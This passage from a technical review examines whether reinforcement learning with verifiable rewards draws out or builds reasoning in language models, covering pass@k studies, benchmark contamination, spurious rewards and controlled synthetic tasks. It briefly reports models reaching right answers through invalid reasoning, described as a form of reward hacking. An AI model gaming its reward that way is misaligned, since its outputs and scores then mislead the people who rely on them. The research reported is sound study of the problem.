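Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the base model might already write the trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. They had the base model and the trained model each write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions matched the lower part of the range for its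 own solutions, so the trained model's solutions were the sort of text the base model tends to write.

Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over a whole solution can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of 1 in 1,000. That token adds only about 0.007 to the average loss, which raises perplexity by less than 1%. Yet the base model would take that step in only one attempt in a thousand. Low perplexity shows that the trained model writes in a way familiar to the base model, but it is weak evidence that the base model would have found the solution.

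Distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the solutions of a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's chains of thought, had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. The researchers concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning while current RLVR can't. But R1 had acquired its way of reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, on a base model nearly a hundred times as large. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one what it would not find alone, but leaves open what reinforcement learning did for the stronger model.

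Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one collection of mathematics problems in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and by GRPO. Every 100 steps, they traced which attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between token positions) contributed to the model's answers. Fine-tuning steadily brought many additional heads into use. Under GRPO, heads came into use and dropped out again as the reward fluctuated, and only a few new ones remained at the end.

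This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how a model uses what it already has. However, the number of heads doesn't measure ability, and the researchers got mixed results when they tested the new heads' role by switching them off. In a small distilled model, this lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In a larger distilled model, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

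### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. A program that picked AIME answers at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would get about 64% of the problems right at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). Language models don't guess at random, but the calculation shows how much luck can raise pass@k when k is large.

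Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves to see whether right answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and checked every solution with a right answer. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without working. The base model then had sound reasoning for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Programming problems offer a further safeguard, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

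Chains of thought are hard to check by hand, though. The paper prints a solution by the 7-billion-parameter base model as an example of correct reasoning on a hard AIME problem. In a town of 900 people, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade, and everyone owns a bag of candy hearts. If 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four? The model first gets a negative number of people, notices that this is impossible and tries again, which shows that base models can already check their work. In its final attempt, it adds up the possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73.

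*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cases explain why base models seem to catch up. The paper proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but with a smaller count of successes. If 4 of 10 attempts reach the right answer but only one does so by sound reasoning, pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 0.83, while CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30.

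The researchers compared the Qwen2.5 32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another team had trained with RLVR. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

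The gains were less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could already solve most of the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics questions and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. The clearest gains came on the AIME tests, which are most like the training problems and also have whole-number answers.

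Another weakness is that the judge learned from a version of R1, so it may favour solutions that spell out every step, as reasoning models do, and mark a base model's shorter solution as incomplete. The researchers report results under three rules, counting a chain as correct if any, most or all of the judgements approve it. This guards against random errors but not against a consistent preference for one style. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

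Wen and colleagues add a mathematical argument for why a reward based only on answers should improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage approaches

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning

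where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. As long as sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer, training reinforces it on average, even though the checker never reads the steps.

This argument explains how RLVR can make sound reasoning more common, but it requires the model to write some sound solutions first, so it is compatible with elicitation. The trained model's lead at 1,024 attempts is also compatible with elicitation, since the base model might succeed after 10,000. The AIME results do show that the base model's high pass@k overstated how often it could really solve the problems.

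When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, sound reasoning on AIME 2024 became more common within the first 20 steps. A change this quick looks more like drawing out an ability than building one. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still came with flawed reasoning.

### Longer and more varied training

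Another reply is that most experiments stop too early and practise only one kind of problem. In a 2025 project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained models for longer and on more varied tasks, because they suspected that earlier experiments had ended before the models began to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite a model called AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The programming result matters more here than a similar one in mathematics would, because luck contributes so little to it.

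Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since pass@256 fell steadily in the run on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. In the same study, Yue and colleagues had the model write 32 answers to each training problem instead of 8. This slightly improved pass@k at large k, possibly by preserving rare solutions, but the base model still scored higher. The researchers left open whether much more training could eventually make a model outperform its base.

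The dispute also depends on how one counts abilities. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It solves the whole problem in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). If training makes each step 99% reliable, the success rate rises to 82%. This looks like elicitation, because the base model would succeed at least once in a few hundred attempts. With 100 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 2 in 10 billion to 37%. The base model would be very unlikely to succeed in any feasible number of attempts, so pass@k would make this look like acquisition, even though the model only learned to take familiar steps more reliably.

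Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model has gained no new kind of step but can now solve problems that it could never have solved in practice. The steps matter more for understanding what next-word training taught the model, while the solved problems matter more for understanding what the trained model can do. Reinforcement learning will tend to look as if it draws out ability on mathematics tests with short solutions, and as if it adds ability on tasks with hundreds of steps.

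These results don't transfer easily to frontier systems, the most capable models of the leading companies. Reinforcement learning is expensive, so most studies of RLVR use models with at most 32 billion parameters, as Wen and colleagues note. The run on Omni-MATH problems used about 460,000 attempts over 450 steps, while R1-Zero, a far larger model, learned from more than ten times as many attempts.

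A larger base model could shift the result either way. It can solve more problems occasionally, which leaves more for training to draw out, but it also finds right answers to harder problems, which gives training more successes to build on. To settle the question for a frontier system, researchers would need its base model and enough computing time to sample hundreds of answers to hard problems from both the base model and the trained one. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that models that act in an environment over many turns and learn from what happens might discover solutions that their base models would not.

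### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math models' performance on mathematics tests even when the rewards were spurious, meaning random or wrong. This is unexpected if reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, because that should require rewards based on which answers are right.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500. In one version, every answer, right or wrong, had a 50% chance of earning a reward. In another, the training program rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Both versions clearly raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500. The same rewards barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or lowered it.

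A coin toss contains no mathematical information, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. To test whether the model had memorized the questions, Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of each one and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question. The table shows how often each base model reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

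| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each one, while Llama did so for 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose questions are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2% for Qwen and 1% for Llama. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

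They also matter for the pass@k comparisons, because Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models and used several of these tests. When a base model solves an AIME 2024 problem once in 1,024 attempts, it may be recalling a solution rather than working one out. But contamination can't explain all of the crossing curves. The base model's 9-point lead at 128 attempts was on Minerva, where there is almost no sign that the model had memorized the questions, and Llama's curves also crossed.

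### A test on fresh calculations

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model can have seen. Each problem in this set, RandomCalculation, is an expression built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, and takes between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate. Many answers have long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. The researchers used a graded one instead:

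r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 50, an answer of 50.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 60 earns 0.40.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length, either 5 or 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards so that worse answers earned more. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach the model something that helps on new problems, but only if the rewards are correct.

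With correct rewards, the model's average reward also exceeded the best that the starting model achieved in 16 attempts at each problem. Wu and colleagues present this as progress beyond the base model's limit, but that limit is low because it rests on only 16 attempts, while other studies use 256 or 1,024. Wu and colleagues think the training extended the model's accuracy on single steps to longer calculations, a gain that can count as either elicitation or acquisition. The average reward of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not exceed its own best of 16 attempts.

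RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also requires long, exact arithmetic rather than a variety of short arguments. Random rewards might have failed on RandomCalculation because its problems were harder, even if the model had never seen either test. New competition problems would be a closer comparison to MATH-500.

### Contamination or the training algorithm

Contamination explains what random rewards might draw out of a model, but not how. A random reward is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's clipping prevents this.

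Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 0.5. Once that probability rises above 0.6, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but allows those that lower it, so it moves back down. Below 0.4, the reverse happens. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only correct decreases. Tokens that were already very likely therefore become likelier, including those in any answer the model has memorized. Wu and colleagues accept this account and point out that the typical token in a long RandomCalculation problem starts nearer 0.5, where the two corrections balance.

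*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clipping causes the gains from random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such rewards several times with clipping and several times without. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping can't be the main cause of the gains. Clipping made the model's output less varied, but this didn't reliably improve its answers.

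Chen and colleagues also dispute that contamination is the whole explanation. Random rewards helped two models outside the Qwen-Math family, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama 8B distilled from R1. In a run without clipping, the distilled Llama's MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained much less. They conclude that a model's strength relative to the training problems matters more than whether it has seen the test.

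The Llama result is weaker than it looks, because the paper describes both the distilled model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH500. The paper's theory also explains less than the paper claims. It compares the advantage that right answers would receive from true rewards with the amount that random rewards take away. If 12 of 16 answers are right, true rewards would give the right answers a total advantage of 12 × 4/16 = 3 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. By the same formula, the expected amount that random rewards take away is also 3, so nothing is left on average to favour right answers. The theory can explain why training on random rewards is steadier for strong models, but not why it improves them.

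Oertell and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, attribute the reported gains from random rewards to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In their experiments, random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) support the memory explanation with evidence from inside the models. They tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it was trained with wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the model's perplexity on the answers fell while its perplexity on the whole text rose, which means it got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. For Llama, both kinds of perplexity rose.

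Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, layer by layer, to see where this restored the right answers. They traced the retrieval of stored answers to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions. This is better evidence of cause than perplexity alone. Copying activity in Llama restored very few answers.

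Their choice of questions is a weakness. For the internal tests, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But some of those questions may have been new to the model, and it could have improved on them for other reasons. They also analysed Minerva as a contaminated test, although the sentence-completion results show that the model had stored hardly any of its questions.

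Stored answers are still the best explanation for most of Qwen2.5-Math's gains on MATH-500 under spurious rewards, because they account for the exact completions, the failure on fresh calculations and the difference between Qwen and Llama. The clipping experiments have made it much less clear how random updates bring the answers out. For the other models that improved, there is not yet a convincing case that either contamination or the algorithm explains the gains.

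### Baselines that understate the base model

Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can come from testing the base model in an unfamiliar format. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns, and a base model has had little or no training on that layout. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with the official template than without it. In their replication, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement only brought it back to the score it could already get without the template. They read this as a sign of recall, but a model that was only getting used to the template would show the same pattern.

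Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on every attempt but puts the answer in the expected format only half the time. Its measured pass@1 is 30%, and training that taught it only the format would double that score. With 10 attempts per problem, the format would hardly matter, since the chance of getting it wrong all 10 times is 0.1%. A baseline lowered by formatting errors therefore exaggerates the gain at one attempt but barely changes the result at large k.

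This probably affected the study by Yue and colleagues, who gave base models no solved examples so that both models in each pair would have the same prompt. They saw that the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.5% on MATH500 with one attempt, and about 75% after reinforcement learning. Some of that 40-point gain may be due to presentation. The main finding still holds because it concerns many attempts (large k), where presentation matters less. A fairer measure of the gain at one attempt would give the base model its best prompt, or give both models equal practice, which almost removed the lead of further-trained models in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

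Spurious rewards can also produce gains of this kind. On LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues found no sign of stored answers, training with correct, wrong or random rewards improved the model's results slightly, and on the same questions each time. If the model had learned mathematics, correct rewards should have helped with different questions than random ones. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to set out its solutions in a standard way.

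### Models with documented training data

With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data directly instead of inferring from the model's behaviour what it has seen.

Yan and colleagues included one such model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, as a control. It showed no memorisation effect when given partial questions. Training with spurious rewards raised its perplexity on both the answers and the whole text, as it did for Llama. Wu and colleagues note that methods that improved Qwen2.5 without correct rewards have failed on OLMo. These results fit the contamination explanation, but OLMo 2 also differs from Qwen2.5-Math in how much mathematics it trained on, so the results don't rule out an effect of mathematical strength.

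A stronger test would apply the pass@k comparison to a fully open model. Researchers could search its training data for each problem that the base model solves only once or twice in 256 attempts. If they found a copy, the base model might have recalled the answer. Finding nothing similar would be much better evidence that next-word training had built an ability that reinforcement learning could draw out.

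## What reinforcement learning can build in controlled experiments

Nobody can list every skill a model might learn from trillions of tokens of web text, even when that text is public. So some researchers generate all the training text themselves, usually for a small model and an artificial task. They know exactly what the model was trained on before reinforcement learning starts, so they can test it on problems it can't have memorised. They can also change one stage of training, keep the rest fixed and measure the difference, whereas studies of public benchmarks have to use existing base models.

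A small model that has seen only one kind of problem may not learn the way a large model does. These experiments can show what reinforcement learning is able to do under known conditions, but not how often those conditions hold in commercial models.

### Problems of known depth

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated school arithmetic. A program generates a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then turns it into a word problem about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. If a zoo has 2 elephants and three times as many lions, finding the total takes two operations. Finding the total number of schools in a town with 2 high schools and three times as many primary schools is the same problem in another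 context. The researchers could therefore vary a problem's depth (the number of operations) and its context separately.

In the main experiment, the models learned by next-word prediction from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations and their worked solutions. Given 128 attempts at each new problem, they could solve nearly all those with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. An attempt counted only if every step and the final answer were correct, so lucky guesses could not raise the share of problems solved (pass@128) as they can on ordinary benchmarks.

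The researchers then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of depth. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on any of the ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. This matches the results on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where base models catch up when given many attempts. On deeper problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were deeper than any in the training data.

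The practice problems had to be at what Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence, where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Rewards soon levelled off with problems of at most 10 operations because the model had little left to learn. They also levelled off with problems of 17 to 20 operations, because the model succeeded too rarely for GRPO to improve it.

The researchers also varied the share of problems with 8 to 10 operations in pretraining, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. Models pretrained on a larger share did better both before and after reinforcement learning, but beyond a point reinforcement learning added less. With a share of 20%, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points.

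Part of the explanation is probably that the models learned to carry out familiar steps more reliably, but a constant error rate per step doesn't fit the base models' results. A model that got each step right 70% of the time would solve 97% of 10-step problems within 128 attempts, but it would also solve 46% of 15-step problems, and the base models solved almost none of those. The base models apparently became less reliable at each step as problems grew longer, and reinforcement learning corrected some of this.

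### A minimum of earlier exposure

To study context, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems of every depth from 2 to 20, plus a varying share of school problems with only two operations. They then used reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every depth. Models did not learn to solve school problems if these were 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. With 1%, they learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

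The model also needed some school problems during reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers kept school problems at 1% of the pretraining data and varied their share in reinforcement learning. Performance on school problems improved little when that share was 0% or 1%, but pass@128 rose by more than 76 points when it was 10%. Performance on zoo problems remained stable even when all the reinforcement learning problems were about schools.

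The 1% threshold depends on the rest of the pretraining data. When the school problems in pretraining covered every depth instead of just two operations, 0.1% was enough, and practice on zoo problems alone then improved results on school problems. It is unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters. In this pretraining, 1% is 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.001% of a collection of 15 trillion tokens.

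Failure with no exposure is less surprising given that a model that had never trained on a sentence about schools had no chance to learn how words about schools relate to one another. Its situation was closer to a pupil facing a foreign language than to one facing a new topic. A model pretrained on the web will rarely lack that kind of exposure.

### Mid-training and rewards for steps

Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. In mid-training, the model continued next-word training, mostly on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning used problems of the same depths. To compare costs, the researchers converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of next-word training tokens:

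T = (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each and L is the length of an attempt in tokens. The factor is 5/3 because each token of an attempt takes about 10 operations per parameter, including a pass through a reference model, compared with 6 in next-word training. With 6 attempts of 2,048 tokens per problem, practice on 102,400 problems takes as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

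The best division of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. On single attempts, the model did best with 80% in mid-training for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and with 80% in reinforcement learning for problems with 15 to 20. On these harder problems, the paper reports a 10.8% advantage for the combination over reinforcement learning alone. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems.

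Mid-training may also help explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning more than Llama models do. Zhang and colleagues cite the OctoThinker study, in which Llama models with reasoning-focused mid-training reached results comparable to those of stronger Qwen models. Memorised tests are another part of the explanation, and the two effects are hard to separate without access to the training data.

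In a final experiment, the reward depended on the reasoning steps as well as the answer. This raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4% to 5% and reduced the number of right answers reached through invalid reasoning, a form of reward hacking. The program that generated the problems also provided every correct step, and these are seldom available for ordinary text.

### When worked solutions are rare

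The models in those experiments always learned from complete solutions, but much text on the web gives an answer without the working. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied training data that mixes the two. Their main task was parity. The input is a row of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product, which is −1 if the row contains an odd number of −1s. A long solution gives the running product after each number, and a short one gives only the final product.

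| Part of the example | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Input | −1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Long solution | −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Short solution | −1 |

The long solution is easy to learn because each step multiplies the previous result by one more number. The short one is extremely hard to learn when d is large because changing any single number reverses the answer. A model that takes 49 of 50 numbers into account still does no better than guessing, so training provides almost no signal that the model is approaching the right rule.

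Let p be the share of long solutions in the training text. The model soon learns to write them correctly, but it also learns how often they occur. It writes a long solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. If p is 0.25, that is 62.5%.

Accuracy is lower still under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Every long solution begins with the first input number, and half of the short guesses happen to match it, so this number has probability (1 + p)/2 and the model writes it first. The probabilities for what comes next are

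continue: 2p/(1 + p), stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Stopping is more likely whenever p is below 1/3. A model trained on data in which 25% of the solutions are long therefore stops after one token and is right half the time, even though it can calculate the parity correctly whenever it writes out the steps.

The experiments matched this calculation. With 50 input numbers and long solutions in 25% of the training sequences, greedy accuracy was still near 50% after about 10 million sequences. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised it to 100%, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. Reinforcement learning worked less well if it started too early in pretraining.

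The gain is easiest to follow in an algorithm that keeps only the correct attempts and trains on them. All the long solutions survive but only half of the guesses do, so the ratio of long to short solutions doubles in each round:

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ / (1 + pₙ)

Starting from 25%, the share of long solutions reaches 40% after one round, above the threshold of 1/3. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified model made of linear predictors. The required training grows only polynomially with d, as long as the share of long solutions does not shrink exponentially.

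This is a clear case of elicitation, because the model could already write the right solution. But a test that took one greedy answer per problem would make it look as if reinforcement learning had created the ability. The researchers saw the same pattern when small GPT-2 models multiplied two 5-digit numbers. When worked solutions made up 10% or 25% of the training data, greedy accuracy was close to zero before reinforcement learning and close to 100% after it.

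Reinforcement learning could not make up for solutions the model had never learned. In the hardest case, 7-digit multiplication with 10% worked solutions, pretraining failed to teach the long method in all three runs, and reinforcement learning failed too.

Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on GSM8K problems after removing the intermediate steps from 95% of the solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on the full solutions. Its accuracy then rose further, and its solutions came to differ from the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think the model was drawing on its original pretraining by then.

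### A graph that defeats next-word training

In the parity task, next-word training works poorly because most examples leave out the steps. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where next-word training fails even though every example contains the full answer. In this task, several paths lead out from a central starting point. The model receives a list of all the links, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and must write the path to the goal.

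Suppose the paths are 5–8–2 and 5–3–9 and the goal is 9, so the right answer is 5, 3, 9. Because the model receives the true earlier tokens during training, it can predict the 9 just by looking up which point follows 3. On longer paths, it can predict nearly every later token this way without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

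Only the choice between 8 and 3 requires looking ahead. The model must trace the path back from 9 to choose correctly, but it can already predict the later tokens with the cheat, so they no longer help teach it to do this. The first choice is then much like a short parity answer, which depends on several steps that the text never shows. In testing, the model picks a path at random and follows it correctly, often to the wrong end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that two versions of GPT-2 and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, did no better than chance, even with two short paths.

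Another criticism of next-word prediction is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but consider it a separate problem, because a model that has learned a good plan could still make mistakes while carrying it out. In the graph task, the model never learns the plan. A perfect predictor would solve the task, so the failure shows that training may not come close to the perfect predictor that Sutskever's detective-novel argument depends on.

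Despite this result, next-word training can teach some planning. The small models that learned from shuffled word problems worked out which quantities they would need before writing the first step. The order of the text also matters. If the solution started at the goal and worked backwards, each step would be a simple lookup, and a model could do this in a chain of thought before giving the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy, training the model to predict several future tokens at once, worked in some settings.

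### Combining two known skills

A third set of experiments tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if f reverses a string and g adds an "x" to the end, then f("cat") is "tac" and f(g("cat")) is "xtac".

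The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had training beyond next-word prediction. In the first stage, they showed it the definition of each function, had it work through examples and kept the correct solutions. They then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on these solutions, so that it had to learn what each name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only the names. For each approach, they trained the model on combinations of some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

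| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Rewards on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Practice on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90% but did not teach the model to combine them. Rewarding the model for combining two functions also helped with deeper combinations, raising accuracy from 1% to 15% on four functions and somewhat on five. The trained model kept its lead in pass@k on the harder combinations, but the base model caught up on easy ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested problems that base models could already solve within a few attempts.

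But the new skill was unreliable. If a model gets single functions right 90% of the time and combines them perfectly, it should solve about 73% of three-function problems and 66% of four-function problems. The actual scores were less than half as high. Some combinations may also have been easier than they looked, since a three-function problem that includes a function with no effect is really a two-function problem. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the task, removed functions that duplicated others or left most inputs unchanged.

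The skill transferred to one other task, Countdown, in which the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model learned the basic skills for Countdown, then practised combining string functions, but not Countdown steps, during reinforcement learning. It reached 35% on Countdown problems of the third difficulty level. It needed the basic skills first because practice on strings taught it only how to combine skills it already had.

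Other experiments support parts of this result. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately rarely helped with problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second required the answer to the first. After practice on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after practice on the problems separately. The gain for a 14-billion-parameter model was smaller, from 70% to 80%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained with rewards on Countdown could handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations, but remained weak on some arrangements.

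Studies disagree about whether a model must have seen combinations before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems made of three to five linked parts helped models whose fine-tuning had included two-part examples, but had no effect on models that had learned only the separate parts. Ma and Anand (2026) go further in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reporting that fine-tuning creates the ability to combine program steps, while reinforcement learning maintains it without extending it to greater depth.

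Yuan and colleagues' model had never seen these 25 functions, but it had surely seen nested functions in the code and mathematics it trained on, which could explain why it needed no further examples. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from rewards to combine newly learned functions, but weaker evidence that it can learn the idea of combination itself this way.

### The case against starting with text

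Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, argue that next-word pretraining is a poor foundation for reasoning. A model can often predict text from familiar patterns without learning the procedure behind it, so what it learns remains tied to those patterns. They think pretraining also leaves the model in a "local minimum", where small improvements don't lead to better methods, and that later reinforcement learning may not get it out. They propose training with rewards from the start, first on artificial tasks with few tokens and then on language. They would also store knowledge in a separate memory so that the reasoning part of the system could be applied to new subjects.

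Their first evidence comes from two unusual programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, and Befunge programs run in different directions across a grid. The prompt explained the language's rules and included examples. The table compares the score of OpenAI's o1 with the best score among five other models from 2024, using the results with ten examples for the printing tasks.

| Task | Best of the other five | o1 |
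|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print two letters | 13% | 65% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 9% | 95% |
| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print two letters | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 2% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

These models could presumably do all six tasks in Python, so their skill did not carry over well to an unfamiliar language. But the tasks were also harder in that language. A Brainf\*\*k program has to build the numerical code for each letter with very simple commands, which requires careful counting. A fair test of transfer would compare the models with programmers who had just learned the same rules.

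The o1 results also count against part of the argument. Han and colleagues attribute o1's lead to reinforcement learning, which the model received after pretraining. If they are right, reinforcement learning can reduce a language model's dependence on familiar forms.

### What a board game can show

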